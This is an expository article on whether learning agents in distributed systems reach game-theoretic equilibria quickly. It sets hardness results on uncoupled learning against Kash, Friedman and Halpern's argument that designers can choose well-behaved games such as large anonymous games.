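# Designer control of the game in distributed systems: why mechanism designers can choose games that learning agents can solve efficiently

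## Games, learning rules and what it means to learn efficiently

A distributed system is a collection of computers, programs or people that share resources without a central controller telling each one what to do. Internet routers form one, and so do the members of a file-sharing network. The designer of such a system writes its rules, but usually cannot work out in advance how each participant should behave, because that depends on what the participant wants and what all the others are doing. A natural answer is to let the participants learn by trying different actions and adjusting to the results.

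Whether this works is a question for game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on other people's decisions. Game theorists have proposed many learning rules and proved that no rule of the usual simple kind settles down quickly in every game. Kash, Friedman and Halpern, in *Multiagent Learning in Large Anonymous Games* (2009), pointed out that the designer of a distributed system may not need a rule that does. The designer "controls the game agents are playing", so the rules only have to work in the games a sensible designer would set. Kash, Friedman and Halpern (2011) developed the argument in a longer journal article with the same title. Judging the argument requires a few concepts, most of which can be explained with one example.

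### Ten agents and two links

A game consists of agents, the actions available to each agent, and a payoff for each agent that depends on the actions of all the agents. A game can also be defined with costs, which are payoffs with the sign reversed.

Suppose ten agents each send traffic over one of two links, and the delay on a link equals the number of agents using it. Every agent wants a short delay. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing*, by Berenbrink, Friedetzky and colleagues, studies the general version of this game, with any number of tasks and resources.

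A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing only its own strategy. Five agents on each link is an equilibrium, because an agent that moved would be the sixth on its new link and would wait longer. A split of six and four is not an equilibrium, because an agent on the busier link can cut its delay from 6 to 5 by moving. It is still an approximate equilibrium, in which no agent can gain more than some small stated amount, here 1. Many of the positive results on learning guarantee only an approximate equilibrium.

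Strategies may also be random. Suppose every agent flips a fair coin to pick its link. Each agent then expects 4.5 of the other nine to be on each link, so its expected wait is 5.5 whichever it picks. Coin-flipping is therefore also a Nash equilibrium, though a slightly worse one than an even split.

### Best replies, all at once or in turn

An agent's best reply is the action that gives it the highest payoff given what the others are doing now. In best-reply dynamics, agents repeatedly switch to their best replies.

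If all ten agents start on link 1, each waits 10 and sees that it would wait only 1 on the empty link 2. If they all reply at once, they all land on link 2, face the same comparison there, and go back. They switch back and forth forever, and every agent waits 10 in every round. The same thing happens from any starting split except five and five. From six and four, for example, the six all join the four, and then all ten switch together.

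Engineers met this problem on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the Internet. Khanna and Zinky (1989), in *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric*, explain it with two regions joined by two equal links, A and B. Nodes chose routes based on each link's reported delay, and they all recomputed their routes when they received the same update. Under heavy load, when A was busy, its reported delay rose and most or all of the traffic between the regions moved to B. The next update moved it back to A, so half of the capacity between the regions was idle at any moment.

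Now let the ten agents move one at a time. Five moves bring them to five and five, where they stop.

| Agents on link 1 and link 2 | Next mover's delay, before and after | Mover's saving | Potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10, then 1 | 9 | 55 |
| 9 and 1 | 9, then 2 | 7 | 46 |
| 8 and 2 | 8, then 3 | 5 | 39 |
| 7 and 3 | 7, then 4 | 3 | 34 |
| 6 and 4 | 6, then 5 | 1 | 31 |
| 5 and 5 | nobody moves | none | 30 |

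The last column shows why the agents must stop. Its entries are found by adding 1 + 2 + 3 + ... up to the number of agents on each link, then summing over the two links. The total is 55 when all ten agents are on link 1 and falls to 45 + 1 = 46 when one moves to the other link. Each drop equals the mover's own saving in delay. A potential game is one with such a function, which assigns each outcome a number that changes by exactly the mover's gain or loss whenever a single agent changes its action. Every improving move lowers the number and there are only finitely many outcomes, so agents who take turns must eventually stop improving, and the outcome they reach is a Nash equilibrium.

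The guarantee holds only when one agent moves at a time. When all ten agents flip together, the potential stays at 55. A claim that best replies converge in a game must therefore specify who moves when. *Resource Allocation Game on Social Networks* (2018) reports the same difference in another game, where best replies converge when players take turns in any order but may not converge when they move together. This matters for the argument from design because Kash and colleagues assume that all agents update at once, while much of the literature on potential games assumes that they take turns.

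Potential games are a well-behaved class, meaning a set of games in which simple learning rules are known to converge, at least under stated conditions such as players taking turns. Two other well-behaved classes will come up often.

A dominance-solvable game is one in which repeatedly deleting actions that are always worse than another leaves a single outcome. Suppose link 2 has a fixed delay of 12 for nine of the ten agents and 9 for the tenth. The nine never wait more than 10 on link 1, so link 2 is always worse for them and can be deleted. With the nine on link 1, the tenth would wait 10 there, so it takes link 2.

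In a supermodular game, each agent wants to raise its action when the others raise theirs. The standard example is a joint project. Kash and colleagues simulate one in which an agent's payoff is 4xy − (x − 5)³, where x is its own effort and y is its partner's, so extra effort adds more to its payoff when the partner works harder. If efforts start out spread evenly from 0 to 19, averaging 9.5, the best reply is 9. The best reply to 9 is 8, and the best reply to 8 is also 8.

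### What a learning agent has to know

An agent in a large system sees little of what happens around it and rarely knows what the others want. Under an uncoupled learning rule, an agent's behaviour depends on its own payoffs and on observed play, but not on the others' payoff functions. Best reply is uncoupled, since an agent choosing a link needs to know only the two loads and its own dislike of waiting. *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (Talebi, 2013) also describes a stricter, "completely uncoupled" kind, in which the agent sees only its own past actions and the resulting payoffs. Such an agent need not know how many others there are, or even that it is playing a game.

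Unlike best reply, which responds only to the present, no-regret learning takes the whole history of play into account. An agent's regret is the average payoff that the best single fixed action would have earned against the same play by the others, minus the average payoff the agent earned. A no-regret rule drives this difference to zero or below in the long run. The ten agents who flip between links each wait 10 in every round. If one of them had stayed on link 1 throughout, it would have waited 10 in half the rounds and 1 in the other half, for an average of 5.5. Its regret is therefore 4.5 per round and never shrinks.

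Some simple rules do better, such as exponential weights, which Roughgarden (2017) describes in *Barbados Lectures on Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics*. The agent keeps a weight for each action and picks actions with probability proportional to their weights. After each round, it multiplies each weight by a factor that depends on how well that action would have done. With k actions, the agent's average regret after T rounds is at most of the order of √(log k / T), whatever the other agents do.

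When every agent learns this way, play approaches a correlated equilibrium, which is a weaker condition than a Nash equilibrium and not necessarily one itself. Suppose a trusted coordinator draws a joint action at random from a known distribution and privately tells each agent its part. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium if no agent, having heard its part, gains by doing something else. Roughgarden introduces the idea with a traffic light, where a driver who sees green knows that the cross traffic has red and drives on. In the two-link game, the coordinator could pick five agents at random for link 1 and send the rest to link 2. An agent that disobeyed would wait 6 instead of 5.

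A coarse correlated equilibrium is a weaker condition than a correlated equilibrium. It requires only that no agent can gain by committing to one fixed action before hearing its recommended action. The two notions can differ when agents have three or more actions, but they coincide when each agent has only two, because committing to link 2 changes only the rounds in which the agent would have heard "link 1". In every game, the average play of no-regret learners approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This set contains every Nash equilibrium but may contain much else, so convergence to it can be a weak prediction.

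### Three demands on learning

It is easy to say that agents "learn to play" a game and mean quite different things by it.

At a minimum, play should converge. Talebi distinguishes a weak sense of convergence, in which the long-run frequencies of play settle, from a strong sense, in which the agents' actual behavior settles. The flipping agents converge only in the weak sense. Each spends exactly half its time on each link, as it would in the coin-flipping equilibrium, but waits 10 in every round instead of 5.5. A network operator therefore can't rely on converging frequencies to deliver the equilibrium's waiting time.

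Convergence also has to be fast. Kash and colleagues observe that users may stay in a system only briefly and that conditions change while they are there, so they ask for a number of rounds that grows more slowly than the number of agents. With two links, a rule that has to try every joint action would face 1,024 of them for ten agents and over a million for twenty. Taking turns is also too slow by this standard. If all agents start on one link, it needs half as many moves as there are agents, or half a million moves for a million agents. Turn-taking also requires someone to keep order, and Berenbrink and colleagues remark that it assumes, to some extent, the central control that a distributed system is supposed to do without.

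Their own rule lets all agents act at once and uses randomness to keep them from all moving together. Each agent looks at one link picked at random. If that link has a lower load than its own, the agent moves with probability one minus the ratio of the lower load to the higher. With all ten agents on link 1, about half would look at the empty link and move, so the expected result after one round is five agents on each link. With many more agents than links, the loads become approximately equal in a number of rounds of order log log m, which hardly grows as the number of agents, m, increases. Exact balance can take much longer. If agents may also move when the loads differ by only one, the expected time to reach it can be exponential in the number of links. Forbidding those moves, a one-line change to the code, reduces the expected time to order log log m + n⁴ for n links, which makes the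 rule practical when there are many links and exact balance matters.

Finally, the outcome should be good for the agents, which fast learning does not ensure. If link 2 in the example instead always has a delay of 10, however many agents use it, then it is an equilibrium for all ten agents to use link 1, since each waits 10 and none gains by switching. Their total delay is 100, while the best arrangement, with five agents on each link, has a total delay of 25 + 50 = 75. Agents who start at the best arrangement leave it in a single round of best replies. The price of anarchy measures this loss by comparing welfare (how well the agents do overall) at the worst equilibrium with the best achievable welfare. Measured in delay, it is 100/75, or 4/3, in this example.

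"Efficient learning" here refers only to the second demand, that agents reach an exact or approximate equilibrium in a number of rounds that stays manageable as more agents are added. "Welfare" refers to how good that equilibrium is.

### What the designer sets and what the agents bring

The designer of the two-link system decides which actions exist, such as whether there are two links or three and whether an agent may split its traffic. The designer also decides how delay depends on load, what agents see and, in some systems, which agents interact with each other.

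What agents see can matter as much as the other parts of a game. When engineers revised the ARPANET's routing in July 1987, they kept the route-finding algorithm and changed only the cost that each link reported. Under the old measure, a heavily loaded line could report twenty times the cost of a lightly loaded one of the same speed. The new measure capped the ratio at three for a typical line and limited how far a reported cost could move between updates, so that traffic left a crowded link gradually. Khanna and Zinky report substantial improvements in delay and effective capacity. Staggering the nodes' decisions would have been a more direct way to keep them from shifting traffic all at once, but it would have required extensive changes to how the network forwarded packets. The case shows that a designer can cure an oscillation without changing the rule by which nodes respond to costs,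 but it isn't evidence about self-interested agents, because these nodes were programs under common management.

Changing how agents are matched is a less obvious way to speed up learning. In the joint-project game, Kash and colleagues first paired agents at random in each round, and learning took about 10,000 rounds, too slow for many uses. They then had all agents contribute to one project and based each agent's payoff on the average contribution of the others. Agents now got information about the whole population in each round instead of just one partner, so they could change actions after a tenth as many rounds.

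The agents bring their preferences and their learning rules. The designer's rules form a mechanism, which becomes a game only once agents with preferences take part. If three of the ten agents distrust link 2 and would accept longer delays to avoid it, the same mechanism yields a different game with different equilibria. A designer therefore controls a family of games and seldom knows which one the agents are playing. The designer has more control when the agents are machines that the designer also builds. Marden and Shamma (2017), in *Game-Theoretic Learning in Distributed Control*, treat both the agents' incentives and their rules for reacting to one another as things to design.

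Most theorists who study learning in games take the game as given and look for a learning rule that works in any game. That may be the wrong test for mechanism designers, who choose the game and may only need learning to work in the games they would choose.

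## The case from hardness: no quick learning rule works in every game

Researchers looking for a learning rule that works in every game have mostly proved that no such rule exists, or that none is fast. These results are a problem for anyone who predicts a system's behaviour from its equilibria. *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras, 2026) describes the usual defence of such predictions, which is that the players "will eventually get there". In some games, agents who follow a simple rule never reach an equilibrium, and in others they would need more rounds than any real system will run.

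### Why agents who know only their own payoffs can miss the equilibrium

Hart and Mas-Colell (2003), in *Uncoupled Dynamics Do Not Lead to Nash Equilibrium*, traced the difficulty to what agents know. They considered rules that run in continuous time and have the form

rate of change of xᵢ = Fᵢ(x; uᵢ),

where xᵢ is agent i's strategy, x is the list of all agents' current strategies and uᵢ is agent i's own payoff function. The function Fᵢ is smooth and involves no randomness, and the agent remembers nothing beyond the current strategies. The rule is otherwise free. It need not even raise the agent's payoff.

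Hart and Mas-Colell studied games with exactly one Nash equilibrium. They required play to converge to it from every starting point, and small disturbances near it to die out at an exponential rate. They proved that no uncoupled rule of this form does both in all such games. This would be easy if agents knew one another's payoffs, since each could work out the equilibrium and move straight to it.

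One of their two proofs uses a game that James Jordan introduced in 1993. Three agents each choose A or B. Agent 1 earns 1 if its choice differs from agent 2's, agent 2 earns 1 if its choice differs from agent 3's, and agent 3 earns 1 if its choice differs from agent 1's. Otherwise, an agent earns 0. In the only equilibrium, each agent chooses by flipping a fair coin.

Now suppose agent 3 earns 1.04 instead of 1 when it plays A against agent 1's B. Agent 3 will randomise only if A and B are equally good for it, which now requires agent 1 to play A with probability 0.51. Agents 2 and 3 still play A with probability 0.5. So agent 1's equilibrium strategy has changed because of a payoff it cannot see.

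In the altered game's equilibrium, agent 1 plays A with probability 0.51 and the others flip fair coins, so a rule that converges in that game must leave agent 1 at rest there. Agent 1 has the same payoffs and sees the same strategies in the original game, so it must stay at 0.51 in that game too, where it should return to 0.50. The same holds for any small displacement and for each of the three agents, so no agent corrects its own errors when the other two are playing their equilibrium strategies.

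This is enough to make the equilibrium unstable in the required sense. Near a resting point, a smooth process behaves like a linear one described by a matrix. Disturbances die out exponentially only if all the matrix's eigenvalues have negative real parts, which would make their sum negative. That sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries, each of which measures how an agent's own displacement affects its own motion. Here those entries are all zero, so the eigenvalues cannot all have negative real parts.

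Hart and Mas-Colell showed that the failure occurs in any family of games that includes all those within some small distance of Jordan's, so it does not depend on special payoffs. But it does depend on the kind of equilibrium. According to *Learnable Mixed Nash Equilibria are Collectively Rational* (2025), for certain classes of learning rules an equilibrium is stable in this strong sense exactly when it is strict, meaning that each agent plays a single action that is better than all its alternatives. In the two-link game, the even split is strict, but the coin-flipping equilibrium is not.

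Hart and Mas-Colell later showed in *Stochastic Uncoupled Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* that uncoupled agents who experiment at random and remember the last two periods can reach a pure equilibrium (one in which nobody randomises) whenever one exists. *Higher-Order Uncoupled Learning Dynamics and Nash Equilibrium* (2025) describes learning rules with extra internal variables, and some of these rules learn the mixed equilibrium of the 2003 counterexample. But no single higher-order gradient rule works in every game, as Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Xiong (2026) note in *Stinespring's Dilation, Universal-NOT, and Limitations of Quantum Uncoupled Learning*.

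Agents can sometimes reach an equilibrium, but it may take them a long time. Babichenko and Rubinstein (2016) note in *Communication complexity of approximate Nash equilibria* that the known uncoupled rules that reach approximate equilibria in general games all rely on exhaustive search. An agent that is doing badly switches to a random action and tries again. Suppose 30 agents have two actions each and the game has one pure equilibrium. If they all pick at random each round, they hit it with probability one in 2³⁰, so they need about a billion rounds on average, or 34 years at one round per second.

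### From bits to rounds

In general, a cleverer rule cannot avoid the search. Hart and Mansour showed this in *The Communication Complexity of Uncoupled Nash Equilibrium Procedures* (2007) and its journal version, *How Long to Equilibrium?* (2010). They used communication complexity, the study of how many bits people must exchange to solve a problem when each of them holds part of the input.

At the start, an agent knows only its own payoff function. With n agents and two actions each, this function is a table with 2ⁿ entries, one for every joint action. With 30 agents, each table has more than a billion entries. An agent can learn about the other agents' tables only by watching play. A choice between two actions conveys at most one bit, so a round of play by n agents conveys at most n bits. If finding an equilibrium takes at least C bits, it takes at least C/n rounds.

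Dividing by n makes little difference when C is exponential. If 30 agents need 2³⁰ bits, they need at least about 36 million rounds. Agents can also carry out any exchange of messages through their actions, at one bit or more per round, so C bits take at most C rounds. The number of bits therefore determines the speed of the best possible uncoupled rule to within a factor of n. Hart and Mansour credit Conitzer and Sandholm with first making this connection, for two-player games.

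The argument assumes nothing about the agents' motives or abilities, so it holds even if they cooperate fully, use their actions to send coded messages, remember everything and calculate without limit. Self-interested agents with a simple rule can't do better, so these bounds are strong evidence against a quick learning rule that works in every game.

The remaining step is to show that C is large. For pure equilibria, Hart and Mansour started from a standard problem called disjointness, in which two people each hold a subset of some large set and want to know whether the subsets share an element. In the worst case, any deterministic method requires them to exchange as many bits as the large set has elements.

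Disjointness becomes a game if the large set consists of all 2ⁿ joint actions and the n agents form two teams, each with its own subset. Everyone on a team earns 2 if the joint action is in the team's subset. Otherwise, two members of the team play matching pennies, where one earns 1 if their actions match and the other earns 1 if they differ. One of the two would always gain by switching, so a joint action missing from at least one team's subset cannot be a pure equilibrium. A joint action in both subsets is a pure equilibrium, because everyone already earns the maximum. Agents that find a pure equilibrium, or establish that none exists, therefore solve disjointness for a set of 2ⁿ elements, which takes 2ⁿ bits.

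The requirement is still exponential, of order 2^(n/2) bits, for agents with four actions each in games where every sequence of improving moves ends at a pure equilibrium, so the difficulty is not limited to games without one.

The difficulty also arises in random games, not only in rare worst cases. Hart and Mansour considered games in which a coin flip decides, for each agent and each combination of the others' actions, which of the agent's two actions is better. Such a game has one pure equilibrium on average, but the probability that it has none stays above some fixed level, and it is hard for the agents to establish that there is none. The expected number of bits they must exchange is again of order 2ⁿ.

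For exact mixed equilibria, Hart and Mansour used an n-agent version of Jordan's game. As in the three-agent game, one agent's equilibrium probability depends on another agent's payoffs. They varied those payoffs to produce a family of games, each with a different value of this probability. Identifying one game in the family takes 2ⁿ⁻² bits, or 268 million bits for 30 agents, and a single agent has to learn all of this information through play.

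This last result is weaker than it looks. Goldberg and Pastink (2018) point out in *On the Communication Complexity of Approximate Nash Equilibria* that the equilibria involve probabilities with exponentially long descriptions. Agents that can tolerate a small error do not need such precision. Hart and Mansour acknowledged that their techniques did not seem to extend to approximate equilibria, which a designer would normally settle for.

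### Approximate equilibria are hard too

Babichenko and Rubinstein proved that, for some fixed error ε and constant c > 0, any uncoupled rule needs at least 2^(cn) rounds to reach an ε-approximate equilibrium in some games with n agents and two actions each. The bound covers randomized rules and holds even if a small fraction of the agents may play anything.

Proving that approximate equilibria are hard to find is more difficult than proving it for pure equilibria, because every game has an approximate equilibrium with a short description, and agents can check a proposed one with very little communication. Babichenko and Rubinstein therefore started from another problem that always has a solution. An enormous network contains a line that starts at a known point, and the task is to find an end of the line. The line must end somewhere, but each point shows only its neighbours on the line, so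 the obvious method is to follow it step by step. Babichenko and Rubinstein divided the information about each point between two people and showed that the two must then exchange exponentially many bits to find an end.

Next, they converted the network into a continuous function f, built so that any point that f barely moves reveals an end of a line. The last step is an imitation game in which one player picks a point x and the other picks a point y. The first player earns more the closer x is to y, and the second earns more the closer y is to f(x). In equilibrium x, y and f(x) nearly coincide, so x is nearly a fixed point of f and reveals an end of a line. Since neither player knows all of f, the full game also rewards the players for correctly announcing the parts they know.

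The bound describes how the number of rounds grows with the number of agents, and the constant c may be tiny. If c were 0.01, the bound would be about one round for 30 agents but about 10³⁰ rounds for 10,000 agents. The theorem rules out a method that stays quick in every game as systems grow, but it does not show that a small system will be slow.

Göös and Rubinstein (2018), in *Near-Optimal Communication Lower Bounds for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, proved a sharper result for two players with N actions each. Finding an approximate equilibrium can require the players to exchange nearly N² bits. One player could send its whole payoff table in about that many bits, so in the worst case essentially no method needs much less communication than sending the table.

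The amount of communication players need depends on how large an error they will accept. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the accepted error is one half, a single message is enough, as Goldberg and Pastink explain. The second player announces its best reply to a row fixed in advance, say the first player's first row, and plays it. The first player then plays that row half the time and its own best reply to the announced action the other half. Each player is, in effect, best-replying at least half of the time, so neither can gain more than one half by changing. With 1,000 actions, the message takes 10 bits. Goldberg and Pastink reduced the error to about 0.438 using a number of bits that grows only as a power of log N, where N is the number of actions. Babichenko and Rubinstein report a later improvement to about 0.382, so the hard cases involve errors smaller than that.

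### Correlated equilibrium needs far fewer bits

Hart and Mansour showed that finding a correlated equilibrium, the kind with a coordinator, takes only polynomially many bits, even though each agent's payoff table has 2ⁿ entries. The size of the tables therefore doesn't by itself mean that finding every kind of equilibrium takes exponentially many bits.

In their procedure, every agent runs its own copy of Papadimitriou's algorithm. At each step, the algorithm generates a mixed strategy for every agent. Each agent uses its private table to compute its expected payoff from these strategies, then broadcasts that one number without having to send the table. After polynomially many steps, the algorithm outputs a correlated equilibrium.

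The following table combines the results of Hart and Mansour, Babichenko and Rubinstein, and Göös and Rubinstein on the number of bits needed in the worst case.

| Equilibrium | n agents, two actions each | Two agents, N actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Nash | order 2ⁿ | order N² |
| Approximate Nash, small error | at least 2^(cn) | nearly N² |
| Approximate correlated | polynomial in n | at most order N log N |
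| Approximate coarse correlated | polynomial in n | a power of log N |

Hart and Mas-Colell had already noticed that uncoupled rules can reach correlated equilibria but not, in general, Nash equilibria. They suggested, half seriously, a conservation law under which the learning process must supply coordination if the equilibrium concept doesn't include it. No-regret learning makes use of this by targeting equilibrium concepts weaker than Nash equilibrium.

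### Hard to compute, even with all the payoffs in one place

The communication bounds matter less when payoffs have short descriptions. If each agent's payoff depends on only a few neighbours, its payoff table is small enough for the agent to announce. But computing an equilibrium from the announced tables may also be hard.

Computer scientists usually show that a problem is hard by proving it NP-complete. As Roughgarden explains, this does not suit Nash equilibrium, because an equilibrium always exists and is easy to check, which makes finding one an easier kind of task. The suitable class is PPAD, the search problems that can be translated into finding another end of a line, given one end and a short program that computes each point's neighbours. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, and Chen, Deng and Teng, proved that finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is PPAD-complete,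 so an efficient algorithm for it would solve every PPAD problem efficiently. Most researchers doubt that such an algorithm exists, but nobody has proved that it doesn't.

Two-player zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, are an exception. Linear programming finds their equilibria in polynomial time.

A game with a short description can still be hard to solve. Babichenko and Rubinstein report a proof that finding even an approximate equilibrium, with a fixed error, is PPAD-hard in network games where each agent has two actions and its payoff is the sum of its payoffs from separate two-agent games with its neighbours. A designer might reasonably build such a system, and its agents could exchange their payoff functions quickly but might still have no efficient way to find an equilibrium.

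These results matter for learning because agents compute when they learn. Babichenko and Rubinstein quote Kamal Jain's summary: "If your laptop can't find it, then neither can the market."

### A loop of equilibria

A third obstacle would remain even with unlimited communication and computation. In *Nash, Conley, and Computation*, Milionis, Papadimitriou and colleagues (2022) studied a two-player variant of rock-paper-scissors, with three actions per player, whose equilibria form a six-sided closed loop. They proved that no continuous, deterministic and memoryless process can have exactly this loop as its destination from every starting point.

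The space of all mixed strategies is solid, while the loop of equilibria has a hole in the middle. A continuous process cannot draw the whole space onto the loop, just as a rubber sheet cannot be pulled onto its own rim without tearing. Play from some starting points must therefore stay away from the equilibria. The proof does not require the rule to be uncoupled, so it applies even to agents who know all the payoffs.

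This theorem relies on a demanding notion of convergence. Biggar and colleagues point out that a process that heads straight for one chosen equilibrium converges in every game. It fails the 2022 test only because its destination is not the whole loop. The game is also degenerate, meaning its continuum of equilibria depends on numerical coincidences in the payoffs. Almost all games have isolated equilibria, and for those Milionis and colleagues describe a process that passes the test. But they also found a set of games in which no such process has exactly the approximate equilibria as its destination. This set has positive measure, so it does not depend on coincidences in the payoffs. The result holds for errors up to about 0.09 when payoffs lie between 0 and 1.

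Biggar and colleagues show that computing even one step of a rule that heads straight for an equilibrium is as hard as finding the equilibrium. They conjecture more generally that if some rule converged in every game and its steps were easy to compute, every PPAD problem would have an efficient algorithm. The conjecture is bold because it covers even rules that take exponentially many steps. It is still open, and they give reasons to think that the usual methods of proof will not settle it. They did prove a related result about rules with an easily computed measure of progress that falls at every step until play reaches equilibrium. If such a rule worked in every game, two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different would be the same.

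In *Homological Barriers to Stable Learning of First-Order Nash Equilibria* (November 2026), Soleymani, Farina and colleagues found a similar barrier in zero-sum games outside the easy kind above. The players choose points in a box, and the aim is only a local equilibrium, where no player gains to first order from a small change. In a simple quadratic example, the local equilibria form a six-edged loop and one separate point. No continuous deterministic rule can both keep all of these points fixed and stably attract play to the set from every starting point. The barrier applies to many common methods with finite memory, such as gradient steps with momentum, and it persists under small changes to the game. It does not apply to random rules or rules that select a single equilibrium.

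For a designer who needs agents to settle quickly, the communication bounds are the most serious of these results. They directly bound the number of rounds of play, depend on no unproved conjecture, and apply even to agents with memory and randomness. The PPAD results are conditional, but they apply to games that agents could describe to one another quickly. The topological results apply to a narrower set of learning rules, and agents can avoid the problem by aiming for one equilibrium, if they can find it.

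### Which games defeat which rules

The communication bounds show that every quick learning rule fails in some game. No single game makes every quick rule fail, because a rule can have any one game's equilibrium built in. For example, ten agents programmed to start with five on each link solve the two-link game without learning anything. The difficulty arises when a rule has to work in a large family of games and the agents cannot find out quickly enough which one they are playing.

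The PPAD results have the same form. Biggar and colleagues state in a lemma that if PPAD problems have no efficient algorithm in general, then every efficient algorithm fails to find a sufficiently accurate equilibrium in infinitely many two-player games. The loop theorem instead gives a single game in which all the rules it covers fail, but this is possible only because it uses a demanding notion of convergence.

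The hard games in these proofs are artificial, and the proofs don't show which games arise in practice. In Hart and Mansour's construction, the payoffs encode an arbitrary subset of all 2ⁿ joint actions, and in their average-case result, coin flips determine what each agent prefers in every situation. In the two-link game, by contrast, ten numbers, the delays at loads from one to ten, determine all 1,024 entries in each agent's payoff table. But the network games show that a compact, natural-looking description is not enough to make a game easy.

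Hart and Mas-Colell list some families of games in which uncoupled rules do converge, including dominance-solvable games, two-player zero-sum games and two-player potential games. They suggest that a game's membership in such a family can give an agent information about the others. In a zero-sum game, for instance, an agent that knows its own payoffs also knows its opponent's. No learning rule is quick in all games, so anyone who counts on agents reaching equilibrium quickly has to argue that their games belong to a family of this kind.

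## The case from design: the designer needs only the games it sets

Kash and colleagues argue that designers can avoid the games in which learning is slow. Their argument has four steps:

1. The designer of a distributed system controls the game that its agents play.
2. The designer therefore needs a learning rule that works in the games it might want agents to play, and can ignore all other games.
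3. The games a designer wants should be well behaved, since nobody would sensibly build a system in which one agent's decisions could affect the others in pathological ways.
4. In well-behaved games, simple learning rules reach equilibrium quickly.

The conclusion is that a designer can leave agents to learn by simple rules, even though every such rule is slow in some game.

The claim that designers' games "should" be well behaved can be read as a prediction about the systems people build, which needs evidence, or as advice to designers, which needs less evidence but makes the conclusion conditional. Kash and colleagues' conclusion is conditional in this way. They say that if designers can find a suitable game on which to base their systems, they can be confident that agents will learn to play it. Most of their article shows that a simple rule works quickly in one large class of games.

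### Two claims that can both be true

Kash and colleagues do not cite the communication bounds, but a comparison shows how their argument avoids them. The bounds have this form:

*For every uncoupled learning rule, there is a game in which the rule is slow.*

The designer needs something different:

*There is a mechanism that serves the designer's purpose, and a learning rule, such that the rule is quick in every game the mechanism can produce.*

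Both statements can be true, because a rule may fail only in games that the mechanism never produces. The words about the designer's purpose are needed because a designer could otherwise make learning trivial by giving each agent a single action, which would be of little use for sharing two links.

A hardness result would refute the designer's claim only if it covered the games that useful mechanisms produce. Many mechanisms cannot produce the arbitrary payoff tables that Hart and Mansour used in their proof for pure equilibria. Suppose 30 agents each choose one of two links and care only about which link they are on and how many others are on it. Each agent's payoff function then has 60 entries, one for each link and each possible number of others on it, from 0 to 29. All 30 agents could announce their complete payoffs in 1,800 numbers. The designer has removed the communication obstacle,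 though not necessarily the computational one, by limiting what payoffs can depend on.

### One mechanism, many games

A designer who cannot choose the agents' preferences controls only a family of games, as the two-link example showed. *On Learnable Mechanism Design* (Parkes, 2004) gives the standard formal definition. A mechanism consists of a set of strategies available to the agents and a rule g that turns their chosen strategies s into an outcome g(s). Each agent i has a type θᵢ, which contains all the private information that affects its preferences, and its payoff is uᵢ(g(s), θᵢ). The designer chooses the set of strategies and g, but not the types.

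Each combination of types gives a different game. If each of the ten agents in the two-link system may or may not distrust link 2, the designer has set 1,024 possible games, and the learning rule has to work in whichever one the agents are playing. Even if the designer shows that learning is quick for typical preferences, it may be slow for the preferences these agents have.

Mechanism designers often deal with private preferences by giving every agent a dominant strategy, one that is best whatever the others do. If each agent has a single dominant strategy for every possible type, best replies converge in one step in every game of the family. Kash and colleagues point out that their own assumption is weaker, because best replies can also converge in games without dominant strategies.

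In 2004, Parkes asked whether designers could build mechanisms whose equilibria simple learning agents readily find. His experiments compared two auction rules under which bidding one's true value is a dominant strategy. In the second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Under the "team" rule, the winner pays nothing and every loser receives a payment equal to the winning bid. Simple learners came closer to truthful bidding in the second-price auction, which also more reliably gave the item to the agent who valued it most. Under the team rule, all agents earn roughly the winner's value, so an agent finds it hard to separate the effect of its own bid from the effects of the others' bids. A designer can therefore choose between mechanisms with the same equilibrium by how easily agents learn it.

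### What a large system requires of a learning rule

Kash and colleagues set three requirements for a learning rule in a large system. An agent should need little information, ideally only its own past actions and payoffs. The number of rounds needed to learn should grow more slowly than the number of agents. The rule should also tolerate noise, because some agents will always make mistakes and payoffs may vary even when nobody changes action. In a gossip protocol, for example, computers spread information by contacting one another at random, so a computer meets different partners from round to round.

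General-purpose algorithms tend to fail at least one of these requirements. Q-learning, a common machine learning method, estimates how much each action is worth in each situation. In its multi-agent versions, an agent keeps an estimate for every joint action, so it has to know what every other agent did. It also has to experience each joint action many times, and n agents with k actions each have kⁿ joint actions.

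If only the number of agents choosing each action matters, the agent can merge many joint actions, and the convergence time falls to order nᵏ. This helps greatly with two or three actions but is not enough in general, because a hundred agents with 20 actions each can still distribute themselves over those actions in about 5 × 10²¹ ways.

A no-regret rule by Hart and Mas-Colell uses only the agent's own payoffs, but it takes on the order of (kn/δ²) log(kn) rounds to come within δ of a correlated equilibrium. For 1,000 agents with two actions each and δ = 0.1, this is about 1.5 million rounds if the unstated constant is 1. The guarantee also covers only the long-run frequencies of play.

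Jason Marden and co-authors designed a rule in which agents usually play best replies but occasionally experiment. It works in games where agents can reach equilibrium by taking turns to play best replies. The proof relies on a particular sequence of experiments, which takes on the order of 1/εⁿ rounds to occur when n agents each experiment with probability ε. With ten agents experimenting a tenth of the time, that is about ten billion rounds. Kash and colleagues note that the rule converged much faster in a simulated congestion game, so these guarantees can greatly overstate the time a particular game takes, but a designer still needs some reason to expect faster convergence.

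### Large anonymous games

Two common features of distributed systems make learning easier. First, payoffs often depend on how many agents do something, not on who does it. For example, a user of a crowded link does not care whose packets cause the delay. Second, in a large population, one agent's choice usually has little effect on anyone else's payoff. Kash and colleagues define large anonymous games by these two features.

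The game has infinitely many agents, a finite set A of actions and a finite set of possible payoffs. Let ρ be the distribution of actions across the population, so that ρ(a) is the fraction of agents who choose action a. An agent's payoff is random, with probabilities that depend only on its own action and on ρ. Let u(a, ρ) be its expected payoff from action a.

Payoffs must also change smoothly with the population's behaviour. Formally, they must be Lipschitz continuous, which means that for some constant K,

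|u(a, ρ) − u(a, ρ′)| ≤ K‖ρ − ρ′‖₁

for every action a and every pair of distributions ρ and ρ′. The distance ‖ρ − ρ′‖₁ is the sum of the absolute changes in all the fractions. If 1% of agents move from one action to another, one fraction falls by 0.01 and another rises by 0.01, so the distance is 0.02. No action's expected payoff can then change by more than 0.02K.

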